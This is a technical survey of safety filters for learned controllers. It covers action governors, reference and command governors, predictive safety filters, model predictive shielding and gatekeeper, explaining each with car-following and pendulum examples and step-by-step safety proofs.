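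This method finds the exact closest safe action, but it can be slow. Ten polytopes with four faces each allow 4¹⁰ combinations, about a million. Solvers rule out most of them without trying them, but the worst-case computing time grows exponentially with the number of polytopes. M has to be large enough not to cut off safe actions, but too large an M makes rounding errors dangerous. For example, if M is a million, a solver that accepts 0.999999 as 1 relaxes the inequality by a full unit.

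The 2020 paper uses this program even for the car-following example. The car's safe region is everything above a convex curve, so it is convex, and a quadratic program without binary variables would give the same answer.

The 2021 and 2022 versions use binary variables differently to handle disturbances. The 2021 version first enlarges the forbidden polytopes by the range of the disturbance's effects, then selects faces as before, without excluding any safe action. In the 2022 version, each binary variable represents one convex piece of the safe set, and the chosen piece must contain every possible next state.

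The single-piece rule excludes some safe actions, so the governor may interfere more than necessary. This doesn't endanger recursive feasibility, because the offline recursion applies the same rule. If the recursion has converged, every state in the computed set has an action that brings all possible next states into one piece, and the program will find such an action as long as it uses the same division into pieces.

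### Bisection towards a backup action

The 2020 paper also offers a cheaper method for plants with a known backup action, meaning one that keeps the next state in the safe set from anywhere inside it. For the car this is full braking. The governor looks for a mixture of the two actions:

u = λu₁ + (1 − λ)u_backup

The governor first tests λ = 1, which is the proposal itself. If that is unsafe, it repeatedly halves the interval between the largest λ that has passed the test and the smallest that has failed. In the example above, the proposal is +2 and the backup is −2. The governor finds +2 unsafe, 0 safe, +1 unsafe, +0.5 unsafe, and so on towards 0. Ten halvings narrow the gap between the safe and unsafe accelerations to 0.004 m/s². Each test only checks whether one point lies in the set. The governor can stop at any time with a safe action because it applies the last mixture that passed.

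Bisection may miss the safe action closest to the proposal, because it searches only along the line from the proposal to the backup action. In the two-motor example, the limit on the total is 1 and the proposal is (1, 1). If the backup action is (−1, 1), which changes only the first motor, bisection arrives at (0, 1), at a distance of 1 from the proposal. The closest safe action, (0.5, 0.5), is 0.71 away.

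If the safe region is not convex, the result may not be the closest safe action even along the line. Suppose the mixtures are safe for λ up to 0.3 and between 0.6 and 0.9. The governor tests 1 and 0.5, which are both unsafe, then converges on 0.3 and misses the safe mixture at 0.9. The result is still safe, but the policy has much less influence on it than it could have had.

The backup action has to work from every state in the set, which is a demanding assumption. Li and colleagues tested bisection on a simulated robot steering around a diamond-shaped obstacle, with a backup that pushes the robot away from the obstacle at constant strength. The robot reached its target without a collision, but the paper does not prove that this backup works everywhere. There is reason to doubt it, because a large safe set can include states from which the robot can only escape sideways, and a push straight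 back would fail there.

In the 2022 paper, Li and colleagues removed the solver altogether by training a neural network to imitate the combined output of a policy and its governor. They did this partly because software containing an optimisation solver is hard to certify. The network cut online computing time by over 95%, but it gives up the safety guarantee, since any imitation error can lead to an unsafe action. They suggest it for applications that can tolerate slight constraint violations.

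### The generalized action governor

The proof above requires that every state in the safe set have an action that leads back into the set in one step. Returnable sets lack this property because the plant may need many steps to return. The generalized action governor of Fang and colleagues, first posted in 2022 and later rewritten, handles such sets by adding a second branch to the algorithm.

It needs a nominal policy π₀(x, v), which steers the plant towards a constant reference v, and a set Π of state-reference pairs. From any pair in Π, the nominal policy with that reference never breaks a constraint. At each step, the governor goes through the following cases:

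- If some action meets the present constraints and brings the next state into Π for every disturbance, the governor applies the one closest to the proposal. (A state counts as being in Π if it forms a pair in Π with at least one reference.)
- If there is no such action but the present state is in Π, the governor hands control to the nominal policy. It picks the reference v̂ that makes the nominal policy's action closest to the proposal, among those that form a pair in Π with the present state.
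- If the present state is not in Π either, the nominal policy stays in control and v̂ keeps its previous value.

In the last two cases, the nominal policy acts as a backup controller. In the earlier example, the returnable set consists of a small region around a 20 m gap with matched speeds, plus the single state of a 30 m gap closing at 4 m/s. No action leads from that state back into the set in one step, so the nominal controller takes over with a desired gap of 20 m. It keeps that reference for several seconds, until some action can bring the car into the region in one step.

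The governor has to hold the reference constant because Π guarantees safety only in that case. After four steps, the car is about 25.6 m behind and closing at 4.2 m/s. If the governor now changed the desired gap to 2.5 m, the linear controller would command an acceleration of about 9 m/s², more than four times the limit.

The proof that the constraints always hold works backwards from an arbitrary time τ, assuming that the first case applied at time zero. If the first case applied at τ, the action at τ meets the constraints by construction. Otherwise, at the last time before τ when the first case applied, the governor's action brought the next state into Π, so the governor could choose a reference at the next step. From the last step, up to and including τ, at which it could choose a reference, the nominal policy has been in control with that reference held constant, starting from a pair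 in Π. By the defining property of Π, no constraint is violated from that step through τ.

The same argument works if the plant starts in Π, even when the first case doesn't apply at time zero. This is useful because a state in a returnable set, like the one with the 30 m gap, may have no action that leads straight back.

This proof doesn't rely on returnability, which Fang and colleagues use for a different result that they call eventual feasibility. It means that after the nominal policy takes over, one of the first two cases will apply at some later step. Without this result, the plant could stay safe but remain under the nominal policy with the same reference forever. Eventual feasibility allows the governor to choose a new reference from time to time, but it doesn't guarantee that the learned policy will ever regain direct control of the action.

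If Π is positively invariant, the extra branch is unnecessary. Whenever the state is in Π with some reference v, the nominal action π₀(x, v) is allowed and keeps the next state in Π, so the first case always applies and the governor reduces to a one-step optimisation. The nominal policy never has to run. It serves only to prove that a safe action exists, and the governor can choose a different one that is closer to the proposal. For linear plants with convex limits, Fang and colleagues use the maximal output admissible set as Π.

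A small returnable set is enough for safety, but it restricts the learned policy more than safety requires. At a 30 m gap closing at 4 m/s, the car is far from danger, since a 6 m gap would be sufficient. A governor with the largest safe set would accept any allowed acceleration there, whereas the generalized governor with the small set from the example overrides the learned policy for several seconds.

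### What "minimal" means

In papers on action governors, the governor's change to the action is often called minimal. The change is minimal in distance at each step, but readers can easily take the word to mean more.

Some authors mean that the filter doesn't change any safe action. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) calls a filter perfect, or least restrictive, if it intervenes only when the proposed action would take the state out of the largest safe set. The definition doesn't specify which safe action should replace an unsafe one. An action governor with the largest safe set is perfect in this sense, but so is a crude switch that brakes fully whenever the proposed action is unsafe. At a 7 m gap closing at 4 m/s, with a policy that always proposes +2, the switch would brake fully for five steps, allow full acceleration for one step, and then brake again.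 An action governor that uses a smaller safe set is not perfect, even if its corrections stay close to the proposed actions.

The smallest corrections at each step also don't necessarily add up to the smallest total. In the same example, the action governor coasts for one step, brakes at 2 m/s² for eight, and then holds the speed. Over the first ten steps, the squares of its corrections add up to 136. Braking at a steady 1.6 m/s² for ten steps brings the car to the same final state, 2 m behind at matched speeds, with a total of 129.6 and a gentler ride. That total is only 5% lower, and the difference disappears if the corrections are added without squaring. Both totals are then 36, because both cars have to lose the same amount of speed.

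The difference can be much larger. Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, simulated a quadrotor flying past two spherical obstacles from 100 starting points. A conventional one-step filter, which used a barrier function to describe the safe set, accumulated squared corrections of 200.5 on average. Their filter reduced this to 101.3. A filter that planned 15 steps ahead reduced it to 83.8, but took over seven times as long to compute.

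Their method trains a neural network W(x) to estimate the total correction still to come from state x. The filter then prefers actions for which the present correction plus the change in W stays below a small tolerance:

W(x(t+1)) − W(x(t)) + ‖u − u₁‖² ≤ η + δ

The tolerance is η, and δ is a penalized slack variable that lets the filter exceed it. In one run, the first proposed command was safe and the conventional filter passed it. The new filter corrected it anyway, incurring a penalty of 0.72, and reduced the run's total penalty from 218.0 to 93.6. The smallest clearance from an obstacle rose from 6 cm to 22 cm.

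A bad estimate from the network can make the filter's corrections clumsy but not unsafe, because the barrier condition remains a hard constraint and the filter can always relax the learned condition. The savings, however, depend on the network's estimates. The network learns the future corrections of one fixed nominal controller, so its estimates go out of date if that controller keeps learning. All the test flights also used the same two obstacles as the training flights.

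Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, point out that the safe action closest to the one the policy proposes is generally not the best safe action. A better one may lie farther away, in a different direction. They instead choose the safe action with the best estimated long-run value Q(x, u). If the estimates are exact for all safe actions, this gives the best possible safe policy. But Q can have many local optima, and searching it at every step may take too long.

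Lin and Xu (2026), in *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters*, propose a compromise that still minimizes the distance from the policy's action but takes the weights from Q. Their weighting matrix measures how sharply Q falls in each direction away from that action. In the two-motor example, suppose that reducing the motors' power by a and b loses 4a² + b² in long-run value. Equal power settings of (0.5, 0.5) then lose 1.25, while the weighted filter's settings of (0.8, 0.2) lose 0.8, the least that any safe action can lose. Lin and Xu prove that their filter always finds the best safe action if Q is exactly quadratic. For other shapes, they bound the loss under smoothness conditions that a learned Q may not meet. The usual safety proof still applies because only the objective has changed.

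All these definitions assume that a safe action exists. With the car 5 m behind and closing at 4 m/s, none does, and an action governor's optimisation has no solution. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hard condition with a penalty, λ times the worst violation that a learned model predicts for the action. If every action leads to a violation, a large λ makes the filter favour the one with the smallest predicted violation. The paper shows that the exact solution's predicted violation exceeds the lowest achievable value by at most D²/λ, where D is the largest distance between two allowed actions. For the car D is 4, so with λ = 100 and violations measured in metres, the excess is at most 16 cm. FAITH approximates this solution with a trained network, and the predicted violation is itself an estimate, so the bound holds only up to learning errors.

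## Reference governors: changing the setpoint instead

At every time step, a reference governor predicts how the plant and its controller would respond if the setpoint stayed constant from then on. A setpoint is admissible if that response stays within every limit, and the governor passes the controller an admissible setpoint as close as possible to the desired one.

### The maximal output admissible set

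The governor's safe set contains pairs of a state x and a constant setpoint v. A pair belongs to the maximal output admissible set, written O∞, if the closed loop never breaks a constraint when it starts from x and holds v forever. The closed loop includes the controller, so a limit on the action becomes a limit on the pair. The state x must also include the controller's memory, if it has any, such as a running sum of past errors.

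A plant with a single number as its state shows what such a set looks like:

x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.5u(t), with u = v − x, |u| ≤ 1 and x ≤ 5

If the setpoint v stays constant, the distance between x and v halves at every step. The action is therefore largest at the first step, so if |v − x| ≤ 1 now, the action stays within its limit from now on.

The limit on the state is harder to check. From x = 4.01 with v = 5.01, the state climbs towards 5.01 and first exceeds 5 at step 7. From x = 4.001 with v = 5.001, it first exceeds 5 at step 10. However many steps a computer checks, some pairs (x, v) will pass the check and break the limit later.

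Ossareh and Kolmanovsky, in *Complexity bounds for the maximal admissible set of LTI systems with disturbances*, note that the exact set may need infinitely many inequalities for this reason, and that engineers usually tighten the steady-state constraint. In the example, they might require v ≤ 4.95 instead of v ≤ 5. The set is then:

|v − x| ≤ 1, x ≤ 5, v ≤ 4.95

These conditions are enough because the state always stays between its starting value and v. In this plant v ≤ 5 would also have worked, but only because the state never overshoots its setpoint.

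For a general linear loop, the constrained output y after k steps is the sum of a steady value and a transient:

y(k) = y_v + C Fᵏ (x − x_v)

Here x_v and y_v are the steady state and steady output for v, F is the closed-loop matrix, and C picks out the constrained quantities. If the loop is stable, the transient shrinks towards zero. When the steady output lies exactly on a limit, even a tiny late overshoot would break that limit, so every future step matters. With a margin, no step can break a limit once the transient has become smaller than the margin.

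Gilbert and Tan's 1991 theory turns this into a finite procedure. The computer collects the inequalities for step 0, step 1 and so on, together with the tightened steady-state constraint, and stops when the next step's inequalities all follow from those it already has. It can stop there because every pair in the set then leads to another pair in the set, so the limits hold at every later step. Unlike the backward recursion for the largest safe set, this procedure doesn't have to consider alternative actions, because the controller already determines the action. *Reference Governor Strategies for Vehicle Rollover Avoidance* (Bencatel, Girard and Kolmanovsky, 2016) estimates that the steps need to cover roughly the time the loop takes to settle, and uses 100 steps of 0.01 s for a car.

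To account for disturbances, Fang and colleagues tighten the limits at each predicted step by the largest total effect the disturbances could have had by then. If a disturbance could shift the state in the example by 0.1 at every step, the total effect would be at most 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + … = 0.2. The highest setpoint would fall from 5 to 4.8, before any margin.

### The scalar rule and its proof

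The simplest reference governor moves the old setpoint along a straight line towards the desired one:

v(t) = v(t−1) + κ(r(t) − v(t−1))

The reference governor chooses the largest κ between 0 and 1 for which the pair (x(t), v(t)) is in O∞. With κ = 1 it applies the desired setpoint unchanged, and with κ = 0 it keeps the old one.

If linear inequalities describe the set, finding κ takes one division per inequality. For example, if an inequality has 1 unit of slack at the old setpoint and the full move to r would use 4, that inequality allows κ up to 1/4. The governor sets κ to the smallest of these ratios, capped at 1.

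The safety proof is short:

1. Assume that (x(t), v(t)) is in O∞. The limits then hold at step t.
2. Holding v(t) for another step continues a response that keeps the limits for ever, so (x(t+1), v(t)) is in O∞ too.
3. At step t+1, κ = 0 is therefore admissible. The governor has at least one solution, and whichever κ it picks gives a pair in O∞.

The argument depends on an admissible initial setpoint and a correct model of the whole closed loop. It holds for any desired setpoint r, so r can come from a driver, a planning program or an untested neural network.

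Safety alone would allow the governor to hold the old setpoint forever. *Command Governors with Inexact Optimization and without Invariance* (Garone and Kolmanovsky, 2021) reviews the argument that the applied setpoint v eventually reaches the desired setpoint r. If r is constant, the distance from v to r never grows, and the steps in v shrink, so the plant comes close to the steady state for v. Near a steady state with a margin to every limit, a move of some fixed minimum size is always admissible, so v reaches r after finitely many steps. If r is not admissible as a steady state, v stops at the best admissible approximation. The tightened steady-state constraint also provides the margin that this proof requires.

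Step 2 of the safety proof fails if the real plant departs from the model. Bencatel and colleagues met this problem in simulations of car rollover. Their governor limited the driver's steering angle so that the wheels on one side would not lift off the road. Because it predicted with linear models, which are inaccurate in hard turns, even the previous steering angle was sometimes no longer admissible. They compared four remedies. Holding the last angle let the car briefly exceed the limit. Relaxing all the limits by the smallest workable factor did little better, and dropping the earliest predicted constraints ended in a rollover. The best remedy let the governor reduce the steering angle towards zero even when the driver was not doing so, which the standard rule with κ between 0 and 1 does not allow.

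### The governor at work

Suppose the example plant starts with x = v = 0 and the desired setpoint is 4. Without a governor, the controller's first command would be u = 4, four times the limit. The governor produces this sequence instead:

| Step | State x | κ | Setpoint v | Action u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1/6 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/5 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1/4 | 2.5 | 1 |
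| 4 | 2 | 1/3 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1/2 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 3.5 | – | 4 | 0.5 |

The setpoint stays 1 ahead of the state until the setpoint reaches 4 at step 6. After that, the original controller runs with the setpoint fixed at 4, and the state's remaining distance to it halves at every step.

Clipping the controller's command gives the same motion. With the setpoint fixed at 4, the controller outputs 4, 3.5, 3 and so on, and clipping reduces each command to 1 until the state reaches 3. From then on, the commands are within the limit. The two methods agree because the action limit is the only constraint that matters on the way to 4 and the plant has no momentum.

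If the desired setpoint is 6, clipping moves the state to 5 at step 10 and to 5.5 at step 11, which breaks the limit. The reference governor stops the setpoint at 4.95, so the state never reaches 5. An action governor would also respect the limit by cutting the action to zero at x = 5.

### Command, extended command and explicit governors

The scalar rule can be slow when there are several setpoints, because a single κ moves them all. Suppose two setpoints both have to go from 0 to 4, and a limit holds the first at 1 for the moment. The scalar rule moves the pair to (1, 1), although nothing stands in the way of the second. A command governor instead picks the closest admissible combination:

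choose v to minimise ‖r − v‖²_Q, subject to (x, v) ∈ P

The matrix Q weights the setpoints, and P is a positively invariant part of O∞. In the example, the result is (1, 4). If linear inequalities describe P, this is a quadratic program with few variables but often many inequalities. The governor also doesn't need to start from an admissible setpoint, as long as one exists, and after a sudden shock it can jump to a new one. Garone and Kolmanovsky warn that such jumps can be erratic and are not always better than holding the old setpoint.

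They also show how to use a solver that stops early, or a set P that is simpler and not invariant. The governor accepts the solver's answer v′ only if it is admissible and satisfies

‖v′ − r‖² ≤ ‖v(t−1) − r‖² − ‖v′ − v(t−1)‖²

with the same weights Q in each distance. Otherwise it keeps the old setpoint. Holding is safe even if the current pair has left P, because the pair is still in O∞. The inequality makes every move pay for itself: the squared distance to r has to fall by at least the square of the step. From (0, 0) with a target of (4, 4), the governor would accept (1, 4) but reject (−1, 4), which is closer to the target than the old setpoint but takes too large a step for what it gains. Since the squared distance cannot fall below zero, the steps must eventually die out, and the convergence proof goes through under a mild condition on the solver.

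All these governors assume that the setpoint stays constant in the prediction. An extended command governor drops this assumption. In the version of Bencatel and colleagues, the predicted setpoint is a constant ρ plus a part that fades away:

v(k) = ρ + C̄x̄(k), x̄(k+1) = Āx̄(k)

The designer fixes the matrices Ā and C̄ in advance, and the governor then chooses ρ and the starting value of x̄. With x̄ = 0 the setpoint is constant, so the extended governor can handle every state that the ordinary one can, and often more. Some choices of the matrices make x̄ a list of free setpoints for the next few steps, so the method resembles model predictive control.

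The explicit reference governor avoids optimisation. *Explicit Reference Governor for Continuous Time Nonlinear Systems Subject to Convex Constraints* (Garone and Nicotra, 2014) uses a Lyapunov function V, which measures how far the plant is from its steady state and does not increase while the setpoint is constant. Each setpoint has a bound Γ, computed so that all the limits hold if V ≤ Γ. The governor moves the setpoint towards r at a speed proportional to Γ − V.

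If V reaches Γ, the setpoint stops. V cannot rise above Γ while the setpoint is constant. As the plant settles, V falls and the setpoint moves again. The same argument applies to nonlinear plants if the engineer can find a suitable V and Γ. Further terms slow the setpoint near its target and keep it a small distance from the limits.

In a continuous-time version of the example, with dx/dt = u and u = v − x, we can represent the action limit with V = (x − v)² and Γ = 1. If the setpoint moves at speed 10(Γ − V), it soon settles about 0.95 ahead of the state, so the plant moves 5% more slowly than the limit allows. The slowdown can be larger in other systems, because the setpoint may be admissible from many more states than those with V ≤ Γ.

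### What stays fixed, and what can learn

The choice between a reference governor and an action governor depends largely on which part of the control system keeps learning, because only the reference governor relies on a fixed controller.

Many systems have a planner that sets goals and a low-level controller that tracks them. According to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Reference Governors* page, placing a governor between the two simplifies both. The controller can be designed mainly to stabilise the plant, and the planner can define the desired outcome in fairly general terms. This arrangement works well with a learned planner, because the planner can change or fail without affecting the safety proof. But *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control* points out that the fallback κ = 0 is no longer guaranteed after the low-level policy is updated,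 so the arrangement does not suit a policy that keeps learning.

A learned low-level policy that no longer changes is a middle case. Bencatel and colleagues also tested a governor that simulates a nonlinear model with a constant command and searches for a safe command by bisection. In principle, the simulated loop could include a neural network. But the governor requires the loop to settle under a constant setpoint, which is difficult to show for a large network.

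An action governor covers both the planner and the low-level controller, because they can only affect the action it receives. This makes it the obvious choice when the low-level policy is learning. When only the planner is learned and the controller below it is proven, a reference governor has the advantage of leaving the feedback loop intact.

A reference governor changes the loop's input, but the controller still reacts to every change of state as designed. A stable loop therefore stays stable, and once the governor's setpoint matches the requested one, the system behaves as if there were no governor. An action governor works inside the loop. While it overrides the controller, the plant follows a different feedback law, and the original stability analysis does not apply. Li and colleagues prove in their 2020 paper that the limits hold and that a solution always exists. They do not prove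 that the plant reaches its target, although it did in their simulations.

The convergence proof for reference governors assumes that the admissible setpoints form a convex set. An obstacle between a robot and its goal can make this set nonconvex. The scalar rule can then move the setpoint up to the obstacle and leave it there, because every setpoint farther along the line to the goal would send the robot through the obstacle.

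### The size of the allowed region

Li and colleagues tested both kinds of governor on a car-following task in which the car starts 18 m behind the leading car, closing at 4 m/s. Both governors kept the car within the limits and brought it to the desired gap of 2.5 m. The action governor allowed a strictly larger region of states, and Li and colleagues attribute its faster response to this.

The table compares the regions for this model by giving the smallest gap from which each governor can enforce the limits. The linear controller's gains are rounded to 0.61 and 1.12.

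| Closing speed | Action governor | Reference governor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 3.0 m | 3.2 m |
| 4 m/s | 6.0 m | 6.6 m |
| 5 m/s | 8.3 m | 9.4 m |
| 6 m/s | 11.0 m | none |
| 10 m/s | 27.0 m | none |

At closing speeds above about 5.3 m/s, the reference governor has no admissible setpoint at any distance. Suppose the car is 100 m behind and closing at 10 m/s. To keep the first command within the limits, the setpoint has to be between about 78 and 85 m. With any constant setpoint in that range, the controller would command braking of 2.8 to 3.8 m/s² three steps later, which exceeds the car's limit. The car is in no danger, since it could brake gently and stop closing long before it came near, but this controller doesn't brake that way when given a constant setpoint. With a gentler controller, the governor would have admissible setpoints at higher closing speeds, but the car would need more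 room.

The effect on the response in the test is much smaller. In a step-by-step calculation with the rounded gains, the reference governor starts with a setpoint of 7.4 m, lowers it to 5.4 m one step later, and lowers it to about 2.5 m after 1.5 s. The closing speed peaks at 5.8 m/s under the action governor and 5.3 m/s under the reference governor. The gap falls below 3 m after 3.5 s with the action governor and 3.75 s with the reference governor. A quarter of a second over an approach of this length would rarely matter when choosing a governor, but a start at 6 m/s would, because the reference governor could not handle it.

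Two replies are open to the reference governor's side. One is that its region is small only because the prediction holds the setpoint constant. In the car-following model, a setpoint that may change at every step is as powerful as the action itself. To obtain an acceleration u, the governor only has to send

v = Δs − (u − k₂Δv)/k₁

An extended command governor can use this freedom. If the car is 30 m behind and closing at 10 m/s, the governor could plan ten setpoints, starting at 14.9 m, that make the controller brake at the full 2 m/s². The car would then be 11.25 m behind and closing at 5 m/s, and from there a constant setpoint of 3.25 m is admissible. However, the governor has to solve a larger optimisation problem, and the controller still has to stay fixed.

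An action governor's region is also not always larger than a reference governor's. The design of Fang and colleagues for linear plants takes its safe states from O∞, so the next state must be one for which at least one constant setpoint is admissible. For the car, these are the same states as in the reference governor's column of the table, so this action governor could not start at 6 m/s either. Its advantage over the reference governor is that the policy driving the car can still change.

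So the region in the 2020 test is larger because Li and colleagues used a set that allows any sequence of actions, not because of where the module is placed.

### Uses with learning

Early work applied admissible sets to a learner's actions rather than its setpoints. *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Z. Li, Kalabić and Chu, 2018) tested this method on a car's adaptive cruise control. The agent learned to save fuel and was penalized whenever a supervisor corrected it. It broke no limits in the demonstration, and the supervisor made fewer corrections as training went on. *Dynamics-Enabled Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Chu and Kalabic, 2019) applied the same idea to a car's active suspension. Neither system put a learned planner in front of a fixed controller, the arrangement that reference governor theory suits best.

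A more recent design puts a reference governor beside a learned policy. Schperberg, Wang and Di Cairano (2026), in *Safe Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation via Combined Model and Learning-based Control*, worked with a four-legged robot that carries an arm and can move an object together with a person. A policy trained by reinforcement learning drives the legs. A conventional controller drives the arm and makes it yield to pushes as if it were attached to a spring and a damper:

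force − reference force = stiffness × displacement + damping × velocity

The displacement is the distance of the robot's hand from a reference position. The controller uses the measured force to calculate how fast the hand should move, and the arm and legs produce that motion together. The reference governor adjusts the reference position and the reference force.

The formula for O∞ does not cover limits on the arm's reach, so Schperberg and colleagues built the set by simulation. They laid a grid over the hand's position and velocity, the force on it, and the two references. They simulated the motion from each grid point until it had nearly settled, and kept the point if the motion broke no limit on position, velocity, force or reach. While the robot is running, the governor looks up the current state among the stored points. If the desired references are not admissible there, it uses the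 closest ones that are.

In the test, the reference position changed abruptly at 5 s and again at 7.5 s. Without the governor, these jumps made the velocity spike above its limit, and the hand could overshoot its position limits. The governor kept both position and velocity within bounds.

The safety guarantee that Schperberg and colleagues describe is weaker than the one for linear plants. The simulations cover only the grid points, and a real state nearly always lies between them. The set also treats the three directions of motion separately. Most importantly for a robot whose legs run a learned policy, the simulated hand moves at exactly the commanded velocity. The real hand's velocity depends partly on that policy, and the set does not account for the policy's tracking errors.

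## Filters that check a backup plan at every step

When a large safe set is too hard to compute, a filter can check at every time step that the plant can still reach a small one without violating constraints. Some filters search for the best backup plan, while others simulate a fixed backup controller.

### The predictive safety filter

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, described a filter that solves a planning problem at every step. Write a(0), …, a(N−1) for the planned actions and z(0), …, z(N) for the states they lead to. The filter's task is then:

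choose a(0), …, a(N−1) to minimise ‖a(0) − u₁(t)‖

subject to z(0) = x(t) and z(i+1) = f(z(i), a(i)), with every state and action within its limits and z(N) in the terminal set

The filter applies a(0) and plans again at the next step. The objective includes only the first planned action. The later actions only show that an escape exists, so they can be as harsh as the limits allow.

The terminal set has a terminal controller that keeps the plant within its limits forever from any state in the set. For the car-following model, the terminal set can be all states with a gap of at least 2 m that is not closing, and the terminal controller can hold the speed constant.

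Suppose again that the gap is 7 m, the cars are closing at 4 m/s, and the policy proposes +2 m/s². After one step at that acceleration, even full braking would leave a gap of only 0.875 m, so no legal plan begins with +2 m/s². The filter returns u = 0, as the action governor did, because one step of coasting leaves just enough room for eight steps of full braking.

### Why the stored plan keeps the plant safe

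The planning problem may have a solution at one step and none at the next. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore add a fallback. If the filter finds no N-step plan, it looks for a plan with N − 1 steps, then N − 2 at the following step, and so on. If it still has no N-step plan when the horizon reaches zero, the terminal controller takes over. The proof that this always works relies on the last successful plan:

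1. Suppose the filter finds an N-step plan at time t and applies its first action. If the model is exact, the plant moves to the planned state z(1), which is legal.
2. At time t+1, the remaining actions a(1), …, a(N−1) still lead from z(1) to the terminal set without a violation. A plan with N − 1 steps therefore exists, whether or not one with N steps does.
3. The same argument applies to whichever shorter plan the filter chooses, so it always has a legal action until the horizon runs out.
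4. By then the plant is in the terminal set, where the terminal controller keeps the limits.

If the filter finds a new N-step plan during the fallback, the argument starts again from step 1. The policy still has some influence until then, because the shorter problem minimises the distance to the policy's proposal. The filter can also apply the next stored action if the solver fails to find a plan that exists, as can happen with nonlinear plants.

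The fallback is unnecessary if the terminal set is positively invariant under its controller. Adding one terminal action to the remaining steps of the old plan then gives a new N-step plan, so the full problem always has a solution. The 2018 version allows terminal sets that the plant may leave, as long as it continues to satisfy the constraints afterwards.

Its pendulum experiment used such a set. A learning algorithm had to swing a simulated pendulum from hanging (0°) to upright (180°) while keeping the angle between −60° and 185°. The terminal set contained angles within 30° of hanging and speeds up to 30° per second, and the terminal controller applied no torque. A pendulum that passes 30° while swinging outwards leaves this set but soon swings back. With a horizon of 20 steps, the algorithm reached upright after eight attempts without a violation. The same learning policy broke the limits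 without the filter. The filter's model was learned from the data, so the guarantee here holds only with a chosen probability and needs tightened limits.

### Horizon and terminal set

The horizon determines which states the filter can handle. In the 7 m example, matching speeds takes eight steps of full braking, so the filter's answer depends on N as follows:

| Horizon N | Filter's answer |
|---|---|
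| 7 or less | no plan exists |
| 8 | brake at −2 m/s² |
| 9 or more | coast (u = 0) |

With N = 9, the filter would also find no plan for a car 100 m behind and closing at 10 m/s, because the plan would need at least 20 steps, although that car is in no danger. A horizon that is too short makes the filter too cautious but not unsafe, because every state with an N-step plan has a safe continuation. These states are exactly those that N rounds of the outward recursion would add to the terminal set.

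A larger terminal set can make a shorter horizon sufficient. With a smaller set, which required the plan in the car example to end with a gap of at least 10 m instead of 2 m, the filter would need a horizon of 19 steps to find any plan and 21 steps to let the car coast. The car would use the extra steps to keep braking after the speeds match, so that the gap opens again.

A simple choice for robots is to require the backup plan to end at a standstill. This excludes many safe plans, because a robot that is still moving may be able to continue safely. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes terminal sets that include every state from which the robot can continue safely. With such a set, a short planning horizon is enough, but computing the set is the hard problem that online planning was meant to avoid.

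### Model predictive shielding

Planning with a nonlinear model can be slow, and a solver may fail without warning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) replaces the search for a plan with a simulation of a fixed backup controller. The shield predicts the state that the policy's action would lead to, then simulates the backup controller from there for up to N steps. If the simulation reaches a known invariant set before it breaks a limit, the state is "recoverable" and the shield lets the policy act. Otherwise, the shield applies the backup controller's action.

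The safety proof is by induction, with the hypothesis that the current state is recoverable. If the shield applies the policy's action, the next state is recoverable because the shield has just confirmed this by simulation. If the shield applies the backup action, the plant moves one step along a path that leads to the invariant set, so the next state is also recoverable.

In the 7 m example, with full braking as the backup, the simulation ends at 0.875 m and the shield rejects +2 m/s². The shield can apply only the policy's action or the backup's, so it brakes at −2 m/s² even though coasting would have been safe. A predictive filter can apply any action in between.

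In return, the shield is simple and fast. Its computation grows linearly with N. It can also stop the simulation at any time, treat the state as unrecoverable and take the backup action, which is still safe.

The backup controller has two parts. A recovery policy drives the plant towards a safe equilibrium, such as a walking robot standing still, and an equilibrium policy keeps it there. Only the equilibrium policy needs a proof. The recovery policy can be a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, because the shield relies on it only where it works in simulation. A poor recovery policy makes the shield intervene more often but does not make the plant unsafe.

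Bastani tested the shield on a simulated cart that moves to the right while balancing a pole, with the pole's angle limited to 0.15 radians. In runs of 200 steps, the length used in training, the learned policy was safe without the shield, and adding the shield only slowed the cart down. In runs of 1,000 steps, the unshielded policy was in an unsafe state almost all the time, while the shielded one stayed safe throughout. A shield without the recovery policy was also safe, but the cart hardly moved because it could not leave the small region around its equilibrium. The safety proof does not strictly cover this experiment, because the invariant set came from a polynomial approximation of the cart's dynamics.

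### Choosing when to switch: gatekeeper

The shield tests only an immediate switch to the backup, so it is too cautious when the backup is weak and the policy would have handled the danger itself.

Suppose a car's backup plan is to brake at only 1 m/s², and the car is 10 m behind another vehicle, closing at 4 m/s. The policy would coast for two steps and then brake at 2 m/s². The shield simulates one step of coasting followed by the backup plan. This ends with a gap of 1 m, which is too small, so the shield overrides the policy. But if the policy ran for five steps before the backup plan took over, the gap would then be 5.56 m and the closing speed 2.5 m/s. Braking at 1 m/s² from there would leave an allowed gap of 2.44 m.

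The gatekeeper algorithm finds such plans by searching over the switching time. It simulates the policy until a candidate time and the backup after that, then chooses the latest time for which the whole path satisfies the constraints and ends in the backup's invariant set. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) calls this path the committed trajectory. If a later search finds no valid path, the plant keeps following the previous committed trajectory, so safety again follows from the stored-plan argument.

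These filters also bound how much worse the committed trajectory is than the best safe one. Until the switch to the backup controller, the plant follows the planner's trajectory exactly, so the penalty for deviating is zero. No safe plan can have a penalty below zero, so the committed trajectory's penalty exceeds the best plan's by at most the amount it accumulates after the switch. If the planner looks 6 s ahead and the switch comes at 4 s, only the deviation during the last 2 s counts. The system can compute this bound as it runs, and a large value is a sign that the backup controller needs work.

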